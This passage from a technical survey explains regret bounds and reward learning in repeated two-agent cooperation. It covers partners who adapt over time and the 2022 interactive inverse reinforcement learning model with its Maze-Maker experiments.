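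Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. It is difficult because the human's current action depends on what the helper has committed to do later. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method that works backwards from the last step. For each state and each human action, it searches for the probabilities over the helper's actions that give the highest true value while making that human action look best under $\hat{P}$. It then keeps the best of these solutions. In the lane example, the method gives the near-even split between the fast and middle lanes. In longer tasks, it is not guaranteed to come close to the best commitment.

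The assumption that the helper knows $\hat{P}$ is also strong. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier preprint, reported experiments in which the helper was useful even with inaccurate beliefs about the human's model. The lane example suggests that the direction of the inaccuracy matters. If the helper thinks the human exaggerates accidents 30-fold, it mostly takes the middle lane and still gets about 8.0. If it thinks the factor is 20, it expects the human to accept the fast lane, but the human overrides it and the pair gets 5.5, the same as with the naive helper. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that knows the task reward but has to infer the human's bias from their actions. The assistant incurs a penalty for intervening and none for staying quiet.

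### A partner who keeps changing

*Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner whose partner adapts to it over $T$ episodes, as a driver probably would while getting used to a new autopilot. The learner knows the reward function and the transition probabilities. In each episode, the two agents choose their policies without seeing each other's choice, and afterwards each observes the other's full policy.

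Radanovic and colleagues assume nothing about why the partner changes. They only limit the change from one episode to the next:

$$\rho_2 = \max_{t,\,s}\sum_b\left|\pi^2_t(b \mid s) - \pi^2_{t-1}(b \mid s)\right|$$

The benchmark is the best single policy the learner could have played throughout, given the policies that the partner actually used:

$$R(T) = \max_{\pi^1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\eta_t(\pi^1) - \eta_t(\pi^1_t)\right]$$

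Here $\eta_t(\pi^1)$ is the long-run average reward per step if the learner plays $\pi^1$ against the partner's policy from episode $t$.

After each episode, the learner uses the reward function and the partner's observed policy to calculate the Q-value of each of its actions. It then favours the actions that have done best in the last $\Gamma$ episodes, counting the latest episode twice because the partner will probably behave similarly next time. A simple version of the algorithm restarts every $\Gamma$ episodes. Since a person might react badly to sudden changes, the main version averages the policies computed from the last one, two, and so on up to $\Gamma$ episodes, so that the learner's policy changes gradually.

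Apart from constants, the regret bound has two terms:

$$T\,\Gamma^{-3/4} \;+\; I_2\,\rho_2\,T\,\Gamma$$

In this formula $I_2$ is a variant of the influence measure, a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole task. A longer window gives the learner more data, which reduces the first term, but the older data describe how the partner used to behave, which increases the second. If $\rho_2$ is at most of order $T^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha > 0$, a window of $T^{4\alpha/7}$ episodes balances the two terms, up to the point where the window covers the whole history. The result is

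$$R(T) = O\left(T^{\max\{1-3\alpha/7,\;1/4\}}\right)$$

| $\alpha$ | Change allowed per episode | Total change allowed over $T$ episodes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | about $T^{0.79}$ |
| 1 | $T^{-1}$ | constant | about $T^{0.57}$ |
| 7/4 | $T^{-7/4}$ | $T^{-3/4}$ | $T^{0.25}$ |

The learner is no-regret for every positive $\alpha$, but the best rate generally requires a partner who is practically fixed, since their total change must go to zero as $T$ grows. The limit on the partner's change per episode also becomes stricter the longer the two work together. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and a constant of 1, the partner may shift at most half a percentage point of probability between two actions from one episode to the next if there are 10,000 episodes, and a tenth of that if there are a million. If the partner's actions don't affect the next state, the second term is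 zero and the requirement is milder. The learner can then use the whole history and get regret of order $T^{1/4}$, provided the partner's change per episode is at most of order $T^{-1/4}$.

The analysis also assumes that the starting state stops mattering after a while, whatever the two agents do. This excludes traps like those in Kosoy's work. The bound grows with up to the sixth power of the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering, so doubling that time can make the bound 64 times as large.

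### Why the change has to slow down

If the partner changes at a constant rate, however long the interaction lasts, $\alpha$ is 0 and the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret. Radanovic and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret against every such partner would also solve a version of the *noisy parity* problem. That problem is to predict whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions in a string of bits is odd or even, given examples that are sometimes wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it, so the limitation is probably not specific to Radanovic and colleagues' algorithm.

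The proof constructs a partner who usually does nothing but occasionally takes an action that determines which routes through a maze are open and which give a reward. Even a partner who acts only 1% of the time can present a completely different maze in every episode while barely changing their policy. A small constant rate of change is therefore enough to make the learner's problem hard. This partner is a worst case, though, and a person whose habits drift steadily in one direction could be much easier to follow. An algorithm for such a person would need assumptions about how they change, and Radanovic and colleagues wanted to avoid making those.

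### Low regret and a good joint result

A learner can have low regret while the pair does badly. If the human never moves the cart, the door-opener earns nothing under any policy, so the door-opener's regret is zero. The benchmark also keeps the partner's policies as they were, although the partner might have adapted differently to a different learner.

Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a condition called *smoothness*, adapted from game theory. Let $\eta^*$ be the long-run joint optimum and $\pi^{1*}$ the learner's half of the best pair. A task is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every policy $\pi^1$ of the learner and every policy $\pi^2$ of the partner,

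$$\eta_{\pi^2}(\pi^{1*}) \;\geq\; \lambda\,\eta^* - \mu\,\eta_{\pi^2}(\pi^1)$$

This puts a floor under what the learner can earn by playing its half of the best pair, even if the partner doesn't play theirs. A no-regret learner does about as well on average as if it had always played $\pi^{1*}$. If its own average reward is $\bar{\eta}$, then $\bar{\eta} \geq \lambda\eta^* - \mu\bar{\eta}$ up to a vanishing error, and therefore

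$$\bar{\eta} \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\eta^*$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the pair gets at least 75% of the joint optimum in the long run. Episodes also have to be long, because in short ones the starting state can lower the result.

For tasks where the reward depends only on the state, Radanovic and colleagues show that $\lambda$ approaches 1, with $\mu = 0$, as the partner's influence goes to zero. In the cart task, by contrast, both $\eta_{\pi^2}(\pi^{1*})$ and $\eta_{\pi^2}(\pi^1)$ are zero if the human never moves, so the inequality can hold only if $\lambda$ is zero, which makes the guarantee empty. Smoothness has to hold for every possible partner, even absurd ones, so it gives little help in tasks where neither agent can succeed alone.

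### When the reward is hidden

Both methods need the reward function, and Kleine Büning and colleagues point out that the learner knows it in both. The helper needs it to predict when the human will override, and the learner of Radanovic and colleagues needs it to calculate Q-values.

A hidden reward also makes it harder to recognise the partner's mistakes. Suppose a second driver has accurate beliefs about accidents but dislikes speed, so that arriving by the middle lane is worth about 6.06 to them and arriving by the fast lane about 5.10. Once the true accident risks are included, the slow, middle and fast lanes are worth 6.5, 6 and 5 to them. The fearful driver expects the same values, so the two drivers respond identically to every commitment. But the fast lane is actually best for the fearful driver, while the slow lane is best for the second driver. A helper that doesn't know the reward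 can't tell the two apart, however long it watches them.

It can do so only by also assuming which goals or errors are likely. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that starts without knowing the reward or the human's biases and infers both while giving advice. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it did better than an assistant that ignored the biases. Kleine Büning and colleagues instead assume that both agents know the true transition probabilities, which rules out the fearful driver.

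## 2022: a model of the whole problem, and what regret is measured against

The door-opening learner never sees the reward, and the person steering the cart may make mistakes. In 2022, Kleine Büning and colleagues combined both problems in one model and proposed a benchmark that accounts for the partner's mistakes.

### One episode, step by step

The two agents play the same two-agent MDP repeatedly. The reward $r(s)$ depends only on the state and doesn't change between episodes. As before, the learner opens episode $t$ by announcing a commitment $\pi^1_t$, the partner responds with $\pi^2_t$, and the two play out the episode.

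The learner then observes either the partner's complete policy ("full information") or only the trajectory of states and both agents' actions ("partial information").

The learner sees no reward in either version, but it learns much more about its partner with full information than from a trajectory. In Maze-Maker, the cart task that Kleine Büning and colleagues built for their experiments, the grid has 49 cells and holds three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. Each reward disappears once the cart collects it, so the state has to record which rewards are left as well as where the cart is, giving 49 × 8 = 392 states. With full information, the learner knows what the partner would do in all 392. An episode lasts about ten steps on average, so a typical trajectory covers at most ten of these states, and the learner sees one sampled choice per visit.

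Kleine Büning and colleagues give two situations in which full information is realistic. The episodes may be very long, which is also why Radanovic and colleagues assumed it, or the learner may repeat a commitment until it has effectively seen the response. But repeating a poor commitment loses reward every time, and the learner can't see what the partner would do in a cell that the cart never reaches, however long it watches.

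### What the learner knows

Both agents know the transition probabilities, and the learner also knows what kind of partner it has. In half of the work the partner responds optimally, and in the other half it is Boltzmann-rational with an inverse temperature $\beta$ that the learner has to estimate along with the reward.

A formula for the value of a pair of policies shows what is missing:

$$V_{\pi^1,\pi^2} = \left(I - \gamma P_{\pi^1,\pi^2}\right)^{-1} r$$

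Here $P_{\pi^1,\pi^2}$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between each pair of states when the agents play these policies, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of the inverse matrix gives the expected discounted number of visits to every state from one starting state. The learner can compute these visit counts, but it doesn't know how much reward a visit brings. For example, it can work out that some plan will probably bring the cart to the north-east corner in six steps without knowing whether there is anything to collect there.

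The shared reward is also an assumption. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow the two reward functions to differ, as they do when a car and a pedestrian with different destinations cross the same intersection. Their learner observes its own reward and has to infer the other one. The 2022 learner cannot see the shared reward, but anything that helps the human also raises its own score.

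### Each commitment is an environment

In Maze-Maker, the learner unlocks exactly two of the four doors around the cart at each step, which gives it six actions. A deterministic commitment specifies which two doors will be unlocked in each of the 392 states, and so defines a complete maze, which can change when the cart picks up a reward. There are $6^{392}$ such commitments, or about $10^{305}$. The learner can also randomise. If it commits to unlocking a door with probability 0.7, the partner faces a door that is unlocked 70% of the time.

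Because the learner can't change the cells, the partner's possible moves, the reward or the discount factor, it can treat each response as a demonstration by the same person, with the same goal, in a new environment. The true reward function must be consistent with all of these demonstrations, so a wrong guess that fits the first maze may fail in the second. Kleine Büning and colleagues illustrate this with three mazes that each have a reward in the top right corner. A simulated partner takes a different route through each, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, applied to each maze separately, produces three different estimates of the same reward function.

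*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this idea on its own. The learner picks the maze directly and aims only to estimate the reward well. In the paper's example, the maze has three goal squares, and the expert always walks to the nearest one while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the learner never learns about the other two goals. The paper's algorithm instead picks the maze in which it expects its current estimate to perform worst. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava.

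A learner in the interactive model can't experiment this freely, because the pair also has to earn its reward in whatever maze the learner picks. A maze that sends the cart on a detour may reveal a lot about the goal, but it also makes the cart arrive late.

The learner's power to design environments also depends on how much its actions affect the transitions. If they don't affect the next state, every commitment produces the same environment, and the problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The problem can't be solved if the partner's actions have no effect on the next state, because the learner then can't infer anything about the reward from them.

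### The best-commitment value

Let $D$ be the probability distribution of the starting state. Kleine Büning and colleagues define the benchmark as

$$V^* = \max_{\pi^1}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim D}\left[V_{\pi^1,\,\pi^2(\pi^1)}(s_0)\right]$$

This is the best-commitment value, the most that the learner could expect to earn if it knew the reward function and how this particular partner responds to every commitment. It is a single number, unlike the optimal value $V^{\star}(s)$ of a one-agent task, which differs from state to state. The regret of one episode is the shortfall below it,

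$$\mathcal{L}(\pi^1) = V^* - \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim D}\left[V_{\pi^1,\,\pi^2(\pi^1)}(s_0)\right]$$

and the cumulative regret is the sum over episodes, $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}(\pi^1_t)$. Both terms are expected values, so it makes no difference to the regret if the partner happens to slip more often than usual in a particular episode.

The response $\pi^2(\pi^1)$ is inside the maximum, so $V^*$ accounts for how this partner would have responded to each alternative commitment. The regret of Radanovic and colleagues instead holds the partner's policies fixed. Suppose the learner leaves every door shut, and the human, seeing this, doesn't bother to move the cart. The regret is zero if the human's policy is held fixed. But the regret against $V^*$ is everything the pair could have earned with the doors open, because the human would then have moved the cart.

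### $V^*$ and the joint optimum

Let $J$ be the joint optimum, which is an upper bound on $V^*$. If the partner responds optimally, $V^* = J$, because the learner can announce its half of the best pair of policies, and the partner can then do no better than play the other half. If the partner makes mistakes, $V^*$ may be less than $J$.

Suppose the cart stands between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1, the other to nothing, and the episode ends when the cart goes through either. The partner is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, so they pick the better door with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%, and the learner can't influence this choice. Then $J = 1$ and $V^* \approx 0.88$, and the pair can expect about 88 points over 100 episodes. The learner's regret is zero measured against $V^*$ but about 12 measured against the joint optimum, even though it couldn't have prevented that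 loss.

Now suppose the learner can lock the door to the empty room, and a partner who tries a locked door can try again. If we ignore the delay, the pair can get the full point every time, so $V^* = 1$. A learner that leaves both doors open has a regret of 12 by either measure. $V^*$ is therefore lowered only by mistakes that no commitment could have prevented.

If $v_t$ is the expected value earned in episode $t$, the two kinds of regret are related by

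$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(J - v_t) \;=\; T\,(J - V^*) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}(V^* - v_t)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the learner does, so both benchmarks rank learners in the same order for a given partner and task. They differ in whether a learner can be no-regret. In the example with the unavoidable mistakes, even a perfect learner's regret against the joint optimum is 12 after 100 episodes and about 1,200 after 10,000, so its average regret per episode never falls. Against $V^*$, sublinear regret is possible and means the learner eventually does about as well as anyone could with this partner. For a partner with fixed habits, this is a strong reason to prefer $V^*$ in a proof.

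The joint optimum is still useful for deciding what to improve. The gap $J - V^*$ is the loss that remains even with a perfect learner, so a large gap suggests training the person or redesigning the task. The joint optimum is also easier to calculate for real people, since it requires only the task and its reward function. Calculating $V^*$ requires knowing how the person would respond to every possible commitment, including ones the learner never tried. Researchers write this response rule themselves in a simulation, but they would have to estimate it for a real person.

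### Partners who change

In the 2022 model, the partner's response depends only on the current commitment, and $\beta$ is fixed. Real people may improve with practice, or get worse if an assistant does too much for them. Suppose a learner's clear and consistent commitments help the partner improve from $\beta = 2$ to $\beta = 4$ in the two-door task. The partner then picks the better door 98% of the time, and regret against the joint optimum drops from 12 points per 100 episodes to about 2. If we recalculate $V^*$ for the improved partner, regret is zero both before and after, so the learner gets no credit for the improvement. If the partner instead becomes careless and $\beta$ falls to 0.5, the pair earns only 62 points, but $V^*$ falls too and regret is still zero.

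Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found a similar flaw in the standard definition of regret. Suppose the opponent always responds to a certain action by making every option equally bad in the next round. An algorithm that keeps playing this action has low regret, since no other choice would have helped in any single round, but it hasn't learned to play well. They proposed *policy regret*, which compares the algorithm's result with what would have happened if it had played differently from the start and the opponent had reacted accordingly. With a human partner, this benchmark would include the skill the person would have gained with a better assistant.

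Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, who might punish the player's first move forever. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the player can repeat each action for a batch of rounds, so that reactions to earlier actions die out. In a standard bandit, this gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The method requires observed losses, so it doesn't carry over directly to a learner that sees no reward. The 2022 model avoids the problem of long memory because its partner remembers nothing from earlier episodes, so a bad first commitment adds only that episode's shortfall to the regret.

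Researchers have used different benchmarks when the human is also learning. Chan and colleagues measure regret against the best arm, so the robot gets credit for helping the human explore. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use a fraction of the reward that the best pair of policies in hindsight would have received. This suits their setting because they design both the human's and the assistant's learning algorithms. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) uses a more tolerant benchmark for games where both players learn.

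### Comparing regret across partners

Since $V^*$ depends on the partner, a lower regret with one person than with another doesn't mean the first pair did better. Suppose the learner in the two-door task can either open both doors or leave both shut. With a partner whose $\beta$ is 0.5, it opens them in all 100 episodes, and the pair earns about 62 points with zero regret. With a partner whose $\beta$ is 10, it leaves them shut by mistake in ten of the 100 episodes, and the pair earns about 90 points with a regret of 10. An experiment with several partners therefore needs to report the reward earned as well as the regret.

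*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. It defines regret as the gap between what a teammate would achieve with its best possible partner and what it achieves with the agent. The method generates new teammates with whom the agent's regret is high. Regret alone can select teammates who do badly with everyone, so the generator is also rewarded for teammates who do well with their best partner.

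They also give a simple example in which no fixed policy has zero regret with every teammate. Two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that always takes the second object has no regret with the first teammate but always fails with the second. An agent that picks at random fails half the time with either teammate. The learner in the 2022 model can do better because it sees how its partner responds and can change its commitment in the next episode.

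The starting state also matters, because with a partner who makes mistakes, the best commitment for one starting cell may not be the best for another. Regret figures from two Maze-Maker experiments with the same partner are therefore comparable only if the cart's starting position has the same distribution in both.

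## 2022: learning the reward from a partner who responds optimally

In the first half of their analysis, Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the partner responds optimally to every commitment and that the learner sees the partner's whole policy after each episode. The best-commitment value then equals the joint optimum, so the pair loses reward only when the learner, not knowing the reward function, commits to a poor policy.

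### What one response rules out

If the partner responds optimally, the action they pick in state $s$, $\pi^2(s)$, has at least as high a Q-value as any other action $b$. Both Q-values contain the same $r(s)$, because the reward depends only on the state, so this term cancels. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, what remains is a comparison of where the two actions lead:

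$$\sum_{s'} P_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s,\pi^2(s))\,V(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s,b)\,V(s')$$

The values $V$ come from the reward through the matrix formula $V = (I - \gamma P_{\pi^1,\pi^2})^{-1} r$. Substituting it gives one condition for each action $b$:

$$\left(P_{\pi^1,\pi^2} - P_{\pi^1,b}\right)\left(I - \gamma P_{\pi^1,\pi^2}\right)^{-1} r \;\geq\; 0$$

Here $P_{\pi^1,b}$ is the transition matrix when the partner takes action $b$ in every state, and the inequality must hold in every row, where each row corresponds to a state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used this kind of condition to characterise the rewards that explain a single agent's policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues substitute the transition probabilities that result from the learner's commitment.

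A reward function that satisfies all these inequalities is *feasible*, meaning that everything the partner has done would be optimal under it. The learner knows every term except $r$, and each inequality is linear in $r$, so each one rules out the rewards on one side of a flat boundary. In Maze-Maker, the partner has three alternatives to the chosen action in each of the 392 states, so one response gives 1,176 inequalities, though many may be redundant. The next commitment adds another 1,176, which may shrink the feasible set but can't enlarge it or exclude the true reward function.

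Suppose the cart stands in a hall with a left and a right exit. The learner decides which room each exit leads to, and the cart stays in the room it enters. Rooms A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 per step. The learner first connects the left exit to A and the right exit to B. The partner goes left, so $r_A \geq r_B$. The learner then commits to offering B or C, and the partner's choice shows that $r_B \geq r_C$. The learner now knows the order of the rooms, but rewards of (100, 1, 0) would explain the same choices.

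To find out where B's reward lies between the other two, the learner can commit to a left exit that leads to A with probability 0.6 and to C otherwise, while the right exit leads to B. The partner goes left, because the left exit is worth 1.2 on average and B is worth 1. If the learner lowers the probability to 0.4, the left exit is worth 0.8, and the partner goes right. From these two choices, the learner can infer that B's reward lies between 40% and 60% of the way from C's to A's. Each further commitment can halve this range, and after ten more it is about 0.02 percentage points wide.

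### Scale and shift

No number of commitments will tell this learner that A is worth 2 rather than 20. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies all values by the same number. Adding a constant $\lambda_2$ to every state's reward adds $\lambda_2/(1-\gamma)$ to every value, which is 10 for a constant of 1 if $\gamma = 0.9$. Neither change affects which action is best, so the partner behaves in the same way under $r$ and under any

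$$\lambda_1 r + \lambda_2, \qquad \lambda_1 > 0$$

This ambiguity is harmless because the best pair of policies is also the same. If $\lambda_1 = 0$, however, the reward is the same in every state, so all policies are equally good. Such a constant reward is always feasible but useless for choosing a commitment. Kleine Büning and colleagues write $\text{Aff}(r)$ for the whole family, with $\lambda_1 \geq 0$.

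The shift would matter if the agents could end the task early, because every extra step would earn the added constant. In the 2022 model, neither agent can affect how long an episode lasts.

### A commitment that reveals the whole reward

Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper shows that one commitment can be enough, whereas the learner in the hall needed a series. Suppose the partner responds optimally and the learner can create any environment, meaning that for every possible set of transition probabilities for the partner's actions, there is a commitment that produces it. Then some commitment $\pi^1$ has an optimal response $\pi^2$ for which the feasible set is exactly $\text{Aff}(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward function.

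The proof constructs an environment with $N$ states in which the partner has two actions. (If there are more, the learner can make the others copies of action 2.) From every state, action 1 leads to each of the $N$ states with probability $1/N$. A partner who always takes action 1 therefore has the same distribution over next states everywhere, so the value of a state is its own reward plus a constant, $V(s) = r(s) + K$. Whether action 1 is better than action 2 then depends only on the expected reward of the next state under each action.

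Let action 2 lead from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $1/N - \varphi_s(s')$. The entries of each vector $\varphi_s$ must sum to zero, so that the probabilities sum to one, and be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. The expected next reward is higher under action 1 by $\varphi_s \cdot r$. Always taking action 1 is therefore optimal exactly when $\varphi_s \cdot r \geq 0$ for all $N$ states.

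The learner now has to choose the vectors so that only members of $\text{Aff}(r^*)$ pass all $N$ tests:

1. Take $N-2$ linearly independent vectors whose entries sum to zero and for which $\varphi \cdot r^* = 0$.
2. Add one more vector, equal to minus the sum of these. The $N-1$ products $\varphi \cdot r$ now add up to zero for any $r$, so if none of them is negative, all of them must be zero. This forces $r$ to have the form $\lambda_1 r^* + \lambda_2$.
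3. For the last state, use a positive multiple of $r^*$ minus its average. Its product with $r$ has the same sign as $\lambda_1$, so the last inequality excludes negative values of $\lambda_1$.

Multiplying each vector by a small positive number makes all the probabilities valid without changing the inequalities. The true reward passes every test, so always taking action 1 is an optimal response. This construction assumes that $r^*$ isn't constant, and a similar one covers the constant case.

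### An example with three states

Let the true rewards be (2, 1, 0). Action 1 leads to each state with probability 1/3, so the expected reward of the next state is 1. The table shows the second action and what the learner can infer if the partner takes action 1 everywhere.

| State | Probabilities of reaching states 1, 2, 3 with action 2 | Expected next reward with action 2 | Inference from choosing action 1 |
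|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1 | $r_1 + r_3 \geq 2r_2$ |
| 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 | $2r_2 \geq r_1 + r_3$ |
| 3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | $r_1 \geq r_3$ |

The first two inequalities together imply $r_1 + r_3 = 2r_2$, so the middle reward must lie halfway between the other two. State 1 must also be at least as good as state 3. Apart from the constant rewards, only (2, 1, 0) and its rescaled and shifted versions meet these conditions.

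In states 1 and 2, however, the partner values both actions equally. The equality depends on this, because an observer can determine a reward exactly only by finding a point where the partner is indifferent. The theorem guarantees that some optimal response reveals the reward, but an indifferent partner might choose a different one. If they take action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the other two states, both tied states give the same inequality, $2r_2 \geq r_1 + r_3$. Rewards of (2, 5, 0), which make the middle state the best, would then also be feasible. If the partner takes action 2 in both tied states, the two inequalities again point in opposite directions and together give the equality.

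A partner who breaks ties at random, with all four combinations equally likely, therefore reveals the reward in half of the cases. Repeating the commitment helps, because any two different responses together give either both inequalities or the equality itself. After two episodes, the chance that the learner still lacks the equality is one in eight. The equality is even easier to infer if the partner flips a coin within the episode, because with full information the learner sees both actions with positive probability and can conclude that they are equally good.

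### Checking a guess

To build this environment deliberately, the learner would already have to know $r^*$, because the vectors $\varphi_s$ depend on it. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore use the theorem to test a guess at $r^*$. The learner builds the environment that would be ideal if the guess were right, observes the partner's response, and uses linear programming to check whether the feasible set then consists of exactly the guess and its rescaled and shifted versions. They conclude that the learner can verify any guess in a single episode.

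Ties make a failed test less reliable than a passed one. Suppose the learner tests the guess (2, 1, 0), but the true rewards are (2, 1.1, 0). The partner strictly prefers action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, so the feasible set is too large and the test correctly fails. But a partner whose true rewards are (2, 1, 0) could respond in the same way by breaking a tie, so a single failed test doesn't refute the guess unless the learner knows how its partner breaks ties. A passed test is conclusive, because the true reward is always feasible. If the learner repeats the test with a partner who breaks ties at random, a correct guess will eventually pass, while (2, 1, 0) will never pass if the true rewards are (2, 1.1, 0).

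The learner can't find the right reward by testing candidates one at a time, because there are infinitely many. But a failed test still narrows the search. In the example, the response shows that the middle reward is at least halfway up, so the learner can move its next guess upwards, as it did with the rooms.

The assumption that the learner can create any environment is the larger obstacle, and Kleine Büning and colleagues call it very strong. The learner would need to be able to make each of the partner's actions lead to any state, independently of the others. With $N$ states and $k$ partner actions, this takes at least $N^k$ learner actions, or nine in the three-state example. In Maze-Maker it would take about 24 billion, but the learner has only six. It can block the cart's way to the next cell but can't move the cart across the grid.

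Other partners reveal more in environments not tailored to their reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who trades off reward against keeping their choices random. This expert's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. They prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, this leaves only an added constant unknown. An optimal partner's choices show only which action is better, so the learner has to search for the points where the partner is indifferent between actions.

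### Algorithm 1

Fortunately, the learner doesn't need to know the whole reward function in order to cooperate well. If it only has to send the cart to the best room, it makes no difference whether B is worth 1 or 1.9. In their work on environment design, Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly argue that demonstrations are wasted on learning the rewards of states that no optimal policy would visit in any available environment. The 2022 algorithm looks for a reward function that is good enough to act on. In each episode it goes through these steps:

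1. Commit to the current policy and observe the partner's complete response.
2. Add the inequalities from this response to those from earlier episodes.
3. Draw a random vector $c$ and find the feasible reward function that maximises $c \cdot r$.
4. Compute the best pair of policies under this reward function, and commit to the learner's half of that pair in the next episode.

The third step is a *linear program*, meaning that it maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and efficient methods exist for solving it. The algorithm considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1. This loses no generality, because every reward function can be shifted and scaled to fit. For example, (2, 1, 0) becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0).

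The solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, and the random vector determines which corner. If that corner is the constant reward, the algorithm draws a new vector, which takes only computing time. Landing on the constant reward becomes common once the learner knows a lot, although Kleine Büning and colleagues call it unlikely. After an ideal response in the three-state example, the feasible set is a line segment from the constant reward (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), and by symmetry half of all draws end at the constant.

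The fourth step is easy because the partner responds optimally. The learner can plan as if it controlled both agents and then announce its half of the solution, which takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions. In Maze-Maker, this is an ordinary one-agent problem with 24 joint actions. The commitment is *greedy*, meaning that it is the best one for the current guess and ignores what the learner might find out by trying another. The random vector is the only deliberate source of variety. The proof that the algorithm is no-regret doesn't need it, but Kleine Büning and colleagues found that it improved exploration in their experiments.

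### When the average regret goes to zero

A greedy learner can get stuck. Suppose the hall now has three doors, to rooms A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0.5 per step, while staying in the hall is worth nothing. The learner can open one door at a time. If it guesses that room B is the best and opens only that door, the partner goes through, since B is better than the hall. The learner would have expected this if its guess were right, so the guess remains feasible. The same happens with the other two doors, so after trying all three, the learner knows only that every room is better than the hall, and it learns nothing more. Its guess still depends on the random vector, so it opens the best door only one time in three, forever. It could learn more by committing to a coin flip between doors A and B at every step, since the partner would then wait at the door to the better room. But a greedy learner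 that thinks one room is the best has no reason to do this.

Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper excludes such cases with an *identifiability condition*. The condition applies to every non-constant reward function $r$ and every pair of policies $(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ that is optimal under $r$ but suboptimal under the true reward. It requires that some optimal response to $\pi^1$ under the true reward be suboptimal under $r$. So whenever a wrong guess about the reward leads to a bad plan, the partner must have an optimal response that would show the guess is wrong. With one door at a time, the guess that B is the best leads to a bad plan, but the partner has no such response.

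The partner might have several optimal responses, only one of which contradicts the guess. If the partner always chose another, the error could stay hidden forever, so the proposition also assumes that the partner chooses uniformly at random among all optimal responses. Under these two assumptions and with full information, the learner's average regret per episode, measured against the best-commitment value, goes to zero with probability 1.

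For each deterministic commitment, the proof groups together reward functions that make exactly the same partner responses optimal. There are finitely many commitments and finitely many sets of responses, so there are finitely many groups. Suppose the learner's guess leads to a suboptimal commitment. By the identifiability condition, at least one of the partner's optimal responses is inconsistent with the guess, and random tie-breaking gives this response a positive probability. If the partner chooses it, the learner can rule out every reward function in the guess's group, because they all make the same responses optimal. The learner can therefore make only finitely many guesses that lead to suboptimal commitments before every remaining guess leads to an optimal one.

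This argument implies that the total regret stays finite, which is stronger than the average regret going to zero. However, the proposition gives no rate, so we don't know how many episodes the learner needs. Counting the groups would give a bound on the expected number of bad episodes, but it would be too large to be useful, because the partner in Maze-Maker has $4^{392}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{236}$, and the probability of a particular response may be as low as one in that number. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave open whether useful upper and lower bounds exist for a given task, and they expect such bounds to depend on how strongly the learner can affect the transitions.

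They describe the assumptions as mild, but the identifiability condition refers to the true reward function, so a learner can't check it in advance. Whether it holds may also depend on small details of the task. In Maze-Maker, the learner has to unlock two doors at every step, which gives the partner some choice under any commitment. A version with one door per step would often leave the partner with only one sensible move.

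### Two test environments

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated partners on Maze-Maker and on randomly generated tasks. In Maze-Maker, the cart starts in the centre of the 7×7 grid, and unlocked doors close after each step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, the cart moves to a random neighbouring cell.

The random tasks have 200 states and four actions for each agent. The transition probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, with restrictions on how much each agent can influence the transitions. The rewards are independent draws from a Beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. These tasks have no geometry, so good results on them can't come from the peculiarities of mazes. The discount factor is 0.9 in both environments.

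The comparison method uses observations of the partner in only one environment. It takes the partner's complete response to a random first commitment and estimates the reward with the maximum-margin method of Ng and Russell. Among the reward functions that explain the observed policy, this method selects the one that separates that policy most clearly from worse alternatives. The experiment then measures the regret of the commitment that would be best under this estimate. More episodes in the same environment would hardly help, because the first already reveals the partner's whole policy there, and a repeat could at most show ties.

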